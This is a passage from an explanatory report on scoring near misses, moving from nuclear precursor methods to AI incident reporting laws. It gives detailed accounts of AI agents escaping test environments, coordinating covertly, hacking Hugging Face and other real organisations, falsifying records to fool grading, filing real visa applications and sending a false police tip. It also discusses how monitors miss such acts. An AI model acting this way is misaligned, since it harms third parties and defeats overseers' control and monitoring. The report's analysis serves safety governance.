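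### Counting the same danger more than once

Statisticians found a flaw in the sum itself. Suppose plants like the hypothetical one above lose outside power a million times, and analysts score each loss.

| What happened | Number of cases | Score for each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators started | 960,400 | 0.00004 | 38.4 |
| One generator failed | 39,200 | 0.002 | 78.4 |
| Both failed, but the crew restored power | 360 | 0.1 | 36 |
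| Both failed, and so did the crew | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 192.8 |

There were 40 accidents, but the scores add up to nearly 193, almost five times too many. The sum is too high because the method counts equipment that failed as failed, but still counts equipment that worked, such as a generator that started, as if it might have failed. Dropping events with low scores, as the NRC does, removes some of the excess.

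Counting at only one stage removes all of it. A million power cuts at a score of 0.00004 give 40 accidents, and so do the 400 double generator failures at a score of 0.1. In practice, power cuts are common enough to count accurately, but the analyst must then trust the model for everything that follows. Double generator failures need less modelling, but a real fleet might have only one or two to count.

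Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, and separately Vicki Bier, proposed estimators meant to avoid the bias. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* set out to compare them with the plain sum, using real precursors from 1990 to 1993. Such a comparison can show how far the methods disagree but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate. Bier and Yi (1995) instead used simulated accidents, for which they set the true rate themselves, in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*.

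Wheatley and colleagues object to the score of 1 that the NRC gave Three Mile Island, because the valve could have closed and prevented the accident. If the NRC scores near misses by the accidents they might have caused, it seems inconsistent to score the accident as if it had been certain.

A near miss that ends harmlessly is also evidence of safety, a problem that Bier and Ali Mosleh examined in 1990 and that also arose with the shuttle's foam strikes. Suppose both generators fail and the crew restores power in time. Engineers should worry less if they already knew how often both generators fail but had seldom seen a crew cope with it. They should worry more if they had thought a double failure was almost impossible. A Bayesian calculation can account for both the failure and the recovery by revising the estimated failure rate of each safeguard after every event. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996)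 developed one for the NRC's data in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*. The result still depends on how sure the engineers were of their initial estimates.

Most critics accepted the method for a more modest purpose. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the ranking of precursors reasonable but advised against trusting the absolute accident rate. They worked for the company that had done much of the original study, so they were not entirely impartial, but Minogue agreed with them. The further along the event tree an outcome lies, he wrote, the more its estimated frequency comes from extrapolation rather than observation, and core damage is at the very end of the tree.

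### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 was the most obvious warning of Three Mile Island, so it is a fair test of the ranking. The NRC has since scored it at one in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor. Of the 15 significant precursors the NRC lists for 1977 and 1978, 11 scored higher. An official with time to study only the worst few would not have reached this one.

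The ranking would have led to a related event. The highest score of those two years, 0.3, went to a March 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where faulty instruments misled the operators and they were slow to restore cooling. Operators at Three Mile Island also misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

A score calculated at the time might have been lower still. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), few if any reactor engineers before 1979 believed that operators would fail to recognise a stuck-open valve, or would cut the flow of water when the reactor was short of it. Those engineers would have treated the crew as a reliable safeguard in their event tree. Sending every plant with similar equipment a plain account of how the valve had confused the crew at Davis-Besse would probably have done more good than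 calculating the score.

Davis-Besse produced another famous precursor in 2002. Inspectors found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The NRC scored the plant's condition at six in 1,000, partly because of two other faults. Debris might have blocked the intake for emergency cooling water, and the pumps might have broken down.

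By then the corrosion had been growing for years. The programme could not score the degraded lid during that time because nobody had looked closely enough to find and report it. A reporting fraction near 100% applies only to the failures that people find.

### Fukushima: one cause, many failures

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators, along with the electrical panels needed to distribute power. Three reactor cores melted. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, one of four outside power lines survived, and the crew saved all the reactors.

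Multiplying separate failure rates badly underestimates how often this kind of accident would happen. The invented plant loses outside power once in 25 years and has a one in 25,000 chance of core damage each time, so independent failures would cause 1.6 accidents per million years. If a flood once in 1,000 years would cut the power, submerge both generators and keep the crew from repairing anything, it would add 1,000 accidents per million years. That is about 600 times as many as all the independent failures together, and adding a third generator in the same basement would not prevent them.

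A flood at the Blayais plant in France had been a warning of sorts. In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the plant's defences and disabled some of its safety equipment. To score that flood correctly, an analyst would have needed a model in which one wave could disable several safeguards. The NRC began routinely including earthquakes when scoring broken equipment only in 2018, and high winds only in 2020. Most of its plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately.

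Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010. One advantage of the method is that when an event fits nowhere on the tree, engineers learn that a branch is missing and can add it before the next event.

The worldwide record suggests how much missing branches matter. At one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.15 accidents in the 15,000 reactor-years accumulated by 2018. Five cores had melted by then, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Even if we count Fukushima as one accident and exclude Chernobyl because of its unusual design, the chance of two or more accidents at that rate was only about 1%. At one per 10,000, the limit for older plants, the chance of three or more accidents was about 19%, so three would not be very surprising. The record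 is therefore evidence against the most optimistic figures, at least for past reactors.

### When a few accidents outweigh all the others

A core damage score does not distinguish Three Mile Island from Chernobyl, although the first released little radiation and the second contaminated large parts of Europe. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, compared the severity of nuclear accidents and incidents around the world by their cost. Chernobyl and Fukushima together had cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

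This is a heavy tail, a distribution of losses in which a few extreme events make up much of the total, so that averages from small events mislead. For events after Three Mile Island, they fitted a Pareto distribution:

chance that an event costs more than x = (minimum cost ÷ x)^α

They found α to be between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.55, accidents that cost at least ten times as much are 0.28 times as common but, because each costs ten times more, add about 2.8 times as much to the expected loss. The same ratio applies to each further tenfold increase in cost, until something limits how costly an accident can be. The cheaper accidents, which supply most of the data, therefore account for very little of the expected loss.

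They also found that after Three Mile Island the median cost of an event fell to less than a third of its earlier level, just as the heavy tail appeared and the worst accidents became far more expensive. Someone who tracked only typical accidents would have concluded that the industry was becoming steadily safer.

Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, determine most of the result. Chernobyl's Soviet reactor lacked the strong containment building that Western plants have, which is a reason to exclude it, but Fukushima alone would still dominate the total because it cost more than the 173 smaller events together. A stronger objection is that cost depends on political decisions, such as how large an area to evacuate. Safety improvements since 2011 may also have changed the tail of the cost distribution, but there have been too few large accidents to tell.

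Wheatley and colleagues (2018) multiply a core damage rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year by an average cost of $100 billion, which gives $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. This would make nuclear accidents a smaller burden on society than fossil fuels. But a Pareto distribution with α below 1 has no finite average, so any average cost depends on an assumption about the worst possible accident, which precursor scores don't provide.

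### What a score for an AI near miss would require

To score AI events the same way, analysts would need a list of the safeguards between an AI system and a catastrophe, the failure rate of each, and an estimate of how often they fail together. Suppose an AI agent tries to send a company's secret files to an outside computer. A permission check should stop it. If that fails, a second AI model that monitors the agent's actions should stop it, and if that fails too, a human reviewer should. In this case, the permission check fails but the monitor catches the attempt.

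| Assumption about the remaining safeguards | Monitor misses the attempt | Reviewer approves it | Chance that the files get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| They share weaknesses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The second row could be right if the monitor had the same blind spots as the agent and the reviewer mostly relied on the monitor's summary. The same near miss would then be 36 times as serious. In this example, uncertainty about shared weaknesses matters more than any likely error in the individual failure rates.

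Published safety cases supply some of what is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical agent that a company uses internally and that might try to leak data. In this example, testers make the agent attempt a leak, and the company measures how often it gets past all the safeguards. This measures joint failure directly, so nobody has to assume that the safeguards fail independently. To score a real near miss, the company could switch off the safeguard that had failed and run the test again.

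If a monitor catches all 300 of 300 staged attempts, its miss rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%, by the rule of three. That bound applies to real attempts only if the testers make the agent try at least as cleverly as it would on its own. A diesel generator can't choose to fail while the other one is under repair, but an agent that wanted to leak files might wait until the monitor was down. Its chance of success would then be much higher than the average from the tests.

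Assessments of real models have relied less on numbers. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined ways its Claude Opus 4 model might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It described the safeguards and the evidence for them but did not combine failure rates into a probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for working through possible harms, modelled on nuclear risk assessment, but its users must supply many of the likelihoods by judgement. Forecasts from samples of a model's output could replace some of those judgements with measurements.

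Sattison thought a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough to give confidence that they include the possible accident sequences. Reactor engineers had spent years on such models by 1979 and still missed important sequences, and AI developers have had less time. Minogue also warned that estimates for reactors went out of date as plants made repairs. Estimates of how often an AI agent's safeguards fail would likewise go out of date whenever the company replaced the agent or its monitor.

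## AI incident databases and reporting laws: what they record and what they leave out

Nuclear regulators can score precursors because the law requires plants to report their failures. Until recently, most AI developers had no such duty, so researchers and volunteers collected incidents from the news. Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, but the main laws cover little that happens before serious harm.

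### Databases built from news stories

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published article about an AI failure. Editors review the article and group it with others about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. Typical entries include Tesla crashes and scams that use fake videos. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also relies on news stories, but uses software to find and classify them.

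The database's founders modeled it on aviation's shared safety records. But news stories seldom explain what went wrong inside a system, and the companies involved have publicly responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since the editors began recording responses. Official investigations can reveal much more. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study's author, who could draw on public reports by transport investigators, identified 24 sources of risk.

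The database accepts near misses as well as harm, but journalists rarely hear about near misses. If an AI agent tries to delete a company's files and fails, the event will enter the database only if somebody makes it public.

A rising count of news stories is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has written that AI incidents are becoming more frequent, but the count also depends on how much people use AI and what share of failures the press covers. Suppose a database adds 300 incidents one year and 600 the next. If people used AI four times as much in the second year and the press covered the same share of failures, each use was half as likely to fail. If use stayed the same but the press covered twice the share of failures, the systems were as reliable as before. If use and the share covered both stayed the same, the failure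 rate doubled.

The count also depends on what the editors treat as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the unsolved questions whether a fault that recurs in thousands of conversations is one incident or thousands.

Estimating the reporting fraction would require a second, independent list of incidents, as in the capture–recapture study of RotaShield. Another database built from news stories would not be independent, because it would draw on the same coverage. Coverage of failures inside AI companies appears to be low. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

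Medical devices are an exception to the reliance on news, because the FDA collects reports of their failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports on roughly 950 devices that use AI and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety. One difficulty is that the FDA designed the system around events such as an injury or a broken part. An AI model that reads scans can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, without any single event for a doctor to report.

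### Europe's "serious incidents"

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
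- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and any other reportable incident within 15 days. They do not have to report near misses. The EU is introducing its high-risk rules in stages, and at least one, a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, will not apply until 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

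Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

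It is unclear how severe an incident must be for this duty to apply. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

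In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. It would not have needed to ask for the number if it had been receiving every report.

### California's "critical safety incidents"

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

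1. **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
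4. **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident.

New York has adopted the same definition, replacing an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

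In California, developers and members of the public can submit reports through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips's article *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Until then, outsiders have little information about the reports, because the public cannot obtain them through records requests and state lawmakers may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025).

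The first total will be hard to interpret, especially if it is zero. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Developers had to report such an incident only if it caused injury or large-scale damage, or involved deception of the kind the law describes, so the total could be zero despite dozens of escapes.

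### The federal guidance of October 2026

Three US agencies have published voluntary guidance that covers much more. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

In this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set or people's ability to oversee it. This counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so it can be two steps away from harm.

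*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case that appears to fit the definition. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months, and officials processed none of them.

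The definitions would probably apply to this case and four invented ones as follows.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California and New York | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical AI system's error leads to one death | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Only if serious harm follows | Yes, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Yes |
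| A model under test files real visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A firewall stops an agent from leaving a test environment | No | Probably not | Yes, as a near miss |

The broadest definitions are in voluntary guidance. The White House has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

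### What a harm threshold removes

Suppose an agent sometimes switches off a safeguard. If this happens 10,000 times, the results might be:

| Result | Number of times |
|---|---|
| No harm | 9,900 |
| Minor harm | 90 |
| Serious harm | 9 |
| Catastrophe | 1 |

If a law requires reports only of serious harm or worse, ten of these events are reportable. Even with perfect compliance, the agent will have switched off the safeguard about 1,000 times, on average, by the first report. There is also a one in ten chance that the first report will be about the catastrophe.

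If every occurrence is reportable but companies notice and report only 6% of them, the first report will come after about 17 occurrences on average, and the chance that a catastrophe comes before any report falls to about one in 600. In this example, reporting a small share of all occurrences gives a much earlier warning than reporting every case of serious harm.

The difference is even greater if a type of failure is either harmless or catastrophic. An agent might ignore its instructions thousands of times without causing harm, then do so in a setting where the result is a catastrophe. Under a harm threshold, that catastrophe would be the first reportable event.

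A threshold also distorts risk estimates based on the reports. Someone who saw only the ten reportable cases would conclude that one failure in ten ends in catastrophe, when the true figure is one in 10,000.

### What a low threshold costs

Reporting every incident can overwhelm the people who read the reports. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. One report per person per week would produce 26 million reports a year, whereas NASA's aviation reporting system received 2.3 million in fifty years.

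Even a far smaller system would be hard to staff well. Suppose an office receives 100,000 reports a year, 20 of which describe true precursors to a catastrophe. Eight analysts, each reading 50 reports a day, could read them all. Each analyst would see two or three precursors a year among 12,500 reports, and would have to recognise them without having seen the catastrophe they lead to.

Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem because they know which equipment keeps a reactor cool and can quickly discard most reports. AI regulators have no comparable list of safeguards, so they must decide what to look for. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes how to sort incident information among California's early design choices, which may last for years.

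### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which incidents a set of rules would miss. They drew on AI laws and on fields such as public health and finance to write eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether earlier incidents had the same cause, and whether a near miss had exposed a wider weakness. The researchers then worked out what an official using these criteria would have done about each of ten incidents.

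| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate for international coordination | State-sponsored hacking with AI help; mass production of sexual or other deepfakes without consent; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of AI training data |
| Send an alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that pursued goals of its own |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use ricin; military targeting with AI; a credible warning sign that people had failed to pass on |

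The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to classify because no single image or conversation seemed severe enough. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The criteria covered these cases only because officials could group events with a common cause. SB 53 doesn't provide for this, though EU rules require financial firms to group related computer failures.

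Two of the three discarded cases, the alleged ricin plot and the missed warning sign, are the kind of early evidence one might expect a reporting system to collect. But the test cannot show how often real laws would miss such cases, because the researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk and applied their own criteria. Their criticisms of the EU and California laws come mainly from comparing the texts.

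For harms that continue all the time, Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks treat fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises an alarm when they exceed a set level. An AI company could likewise report when the rate of disturbing conversations rose sharply, which would replace millions of reports with one. This method suits common harms better than rare precursors. If a company averages one attempt a year to disable a safeguard, it will see three or more in about 8% of years by chance alone, so a jump from one to three would be weak evidence that the underlying rate had risen.

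### Failures that automatic monitors miss

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors might have found those incidents later or not at all. The figure covers only detected incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many both people and monitors missed.

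Another of Anthropic's cases shows how long detection can take. According to Hoefer, one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 15-day reporting deadline would not have shortened the two months before anyone at the company knew.

Developers are even less able to detect incidents when customers download a model and run it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend collecting reports from everyone who deploys AI, as well as from the companies that train it.

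### Which remedies would help at which step

Between them, the main proposals would strengthen every step from noticing an event to acting on it.

| Proposal | Step it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by users, workers and other outsiders | Noticing | Harmless failures inside a company |
| A duty to report near misses | Reporting | Near misses that nobody notices |
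| Legal protection for people and companies that report | Reporting | Reports that nobody understands |
| Common categories and independent investigators | Recognising | Warnings that managers ignore |
| Power to order a shutdown | Acting | Dangers that officials have not recognised |

CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each misses events that another might record. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Accepting reports from more kinds of people would help most with harms that people outside the company can see.

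A duty to report near misses would bring in more of the failures that only a company's own staff can see. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended one, along with ways to encourage early and candid reporting. But the duty is hard to enforce when the only evidence of a near miss is in the company's own logs. Companies that look carefully for near misses would also have more to report than companies that don't look, so officials would have to avoid treating a high count as a sign of a bad company.

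Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, is meant to make companies less reluctant to report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation dealt with this by sending reports to NASA, which could not punish pilots. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. A safe harbour could then protect what a company says in a voluntary report without shielding the company from an investigation that starts independently of the report.

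Publishing the reports would let outside researchers look for patterns that officials had missed, but it could also make companies less candid. Anonymised summaries are a compromise, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which company was involved. Removing enough detail to prevent this could also remove the explanation of the failure. A regulator could instead give full reports to independent investigators and publish their findings, much as the NTSB publishes its own findings after an air crash.

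None of these measures guarantees that anyone will act. California's November 2026 recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power could help when officials already agree that a model is dangerous, but they seldom agree after a near miss. A regulator may therefore need milder options, such as requiring a company to fix a safeguard before it resumes a test.

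## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026: warnings seen but not reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The test measured how well the agents could hack, so OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it builds into its products. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack a real company. They did so to try to improve their scores on the test.

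They obtained login details, some private data and four private collections of code, but injured nobody. OpenAI later called the event a "warning shot". The case is a good test of the reporting chain because staff at OpenAI had seen related behaviour about six weeks before the break-in.

### Five warnings

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company released with it on 26 August. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

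| Date | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
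| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test, and the next day it found the link to Hugging Face |

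The response failed at a different step each time. In late May, people noticed the behaviour, but the news did not reach the leaders who would need it, much as the lesson of the stuck valve stayed inside the Davis-Besse plant. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the message board to communicate, but the staff on call did not think this was serious enough to stop the test. On 5 July, staff acted, but they treated the problem as a security hole and patched it. The agents still had the same tasks and habits, and by 8 July they had found another way to the internet.

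Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July had not contributed to the break-in. Responders investigating that alert found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

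Other warnings appeared in the reasoning that these models write out before they act, but nobody read them. Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and withdrew from it. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read such reasoning but was not running them on these tests.

### Judging the June decision

The decision on 27 June may have been less careless than it looks. Hacking alerts are expected during a hacking test, and the staff on call could not know that a break-in at another company would follow. But the responders had also found agents communicating in a way that OpenAI had not allowed and that was not part of the test.

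OpenAI's technical report records the decision but does not explain it, and outsiders cannot explain it either. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it omits the sighting in late May. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

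They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents but very little about the staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. After an air crash, the NTSB would have asked who saw the first warning and whom they told. State attorneys general may still ask this. California's has opened an investigation, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

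### Whether the law required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death, injury or enormous damage, none of which the break-in had caused, so only the fourth category, for deceptive models, could have applied.

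In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that coverage was arguable. The table combines their analysis with facts OpenAI published a month later.

| Condition in the law | Reason to think the break-in met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions | They were trying to fool the test's automatic marking, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to fool people |
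| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test was meant to measure hacking skill | The deception still took place during a test |
| It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | OpenAI called it a warning about possible loss of control | Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition the hardest to satisfy. They also objected to the law's structure, because a company may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether a model was being deceptive or how much danger it posed, even though a report is meant to start that kind of investigation.

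California's officials replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, since a stolen staff password may reveal nothing about AI, but a rule could exclude ordinary thefts and still cover this case. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, demonstrate dangerous abilities, or expose a failure of safeguards. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, when the public has no access to the model and no customer can complain.

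Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. These might have uncovered weak monitoring, though an audit completed before May could not have found the message board.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch regard the break-in as reportable under the European definition of a serious incident, which sets no minimum number of casualties and does not depend on deception. But GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons with one another.

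A duty to report the break-in would not have made it public sooner, because OpenAI announced it within two days of the 19 July alert. The earlier events were the ones worth reporting. If a law had given OpenAI 15 days to report what its team saw in late May, regulators would have known by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Under the same deadline, a report of the 27 June alert would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

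### Searching old logs for similar cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each case, the model had been told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

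Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a model put malicious software on a public website, and 15 outside systems ran it. The website's automatic defences removed the software after about an hour but did not alert Anthropic, which could have stopped the model. Anthropic learned of the event only from its own search.

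Anthropic's first search also missed some runs with internet access. The company found them in August while assembling records for an investigation by METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (written records of what a model did). A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

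The American broadcaster KRDO reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 hacking challenges and found 10 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

| Search | Runs with unauthorised action | Records or challenges examined | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
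| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The September search covered hundreds of millions more records, and in many of them the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. The British institute's rate is far higher, but the institute had deliberately given models internet access in at least its most serious case, and it may have counted milder actions. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and an open internet connection.

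Even with the right exposure, a search gives only a lower limit on the number of incidents. The total also depends on how much the searchers covered and how much they overlooked:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (share of relevant records searched × share of incidents the search detects)

If a company searches half of the relevant records with a method that detects half of the incidents, four known cases suggest a true total of 16. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what those shares are for its own search. The September search found all four known incidents, but a method that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such cases, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three. Anthropic's staff also knew in advance what these four looked like.

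Such searches may overlook serious incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents from July and found that they would have missed the one that concerned the company most. The model in that incident had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, so the monitor, also an AI model, classified its actions as harmless. Staff had made a similar mistake in July, when the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, partly because the models had called the internet a simulation. The company withdrew that judgement in September after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

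Other disclosures provide even less data for calculating a rate. Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real company during a safety test, but we can't calculate a rate from that event without knowing how many tests Meta examined. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

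It is also unclear whether Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed until July. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked a second time whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed odd activity before 23 July, after the company's first reply did not address the question.

### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed some cases that it judged much less severe than the break-ins and said had done little harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, which include submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data.

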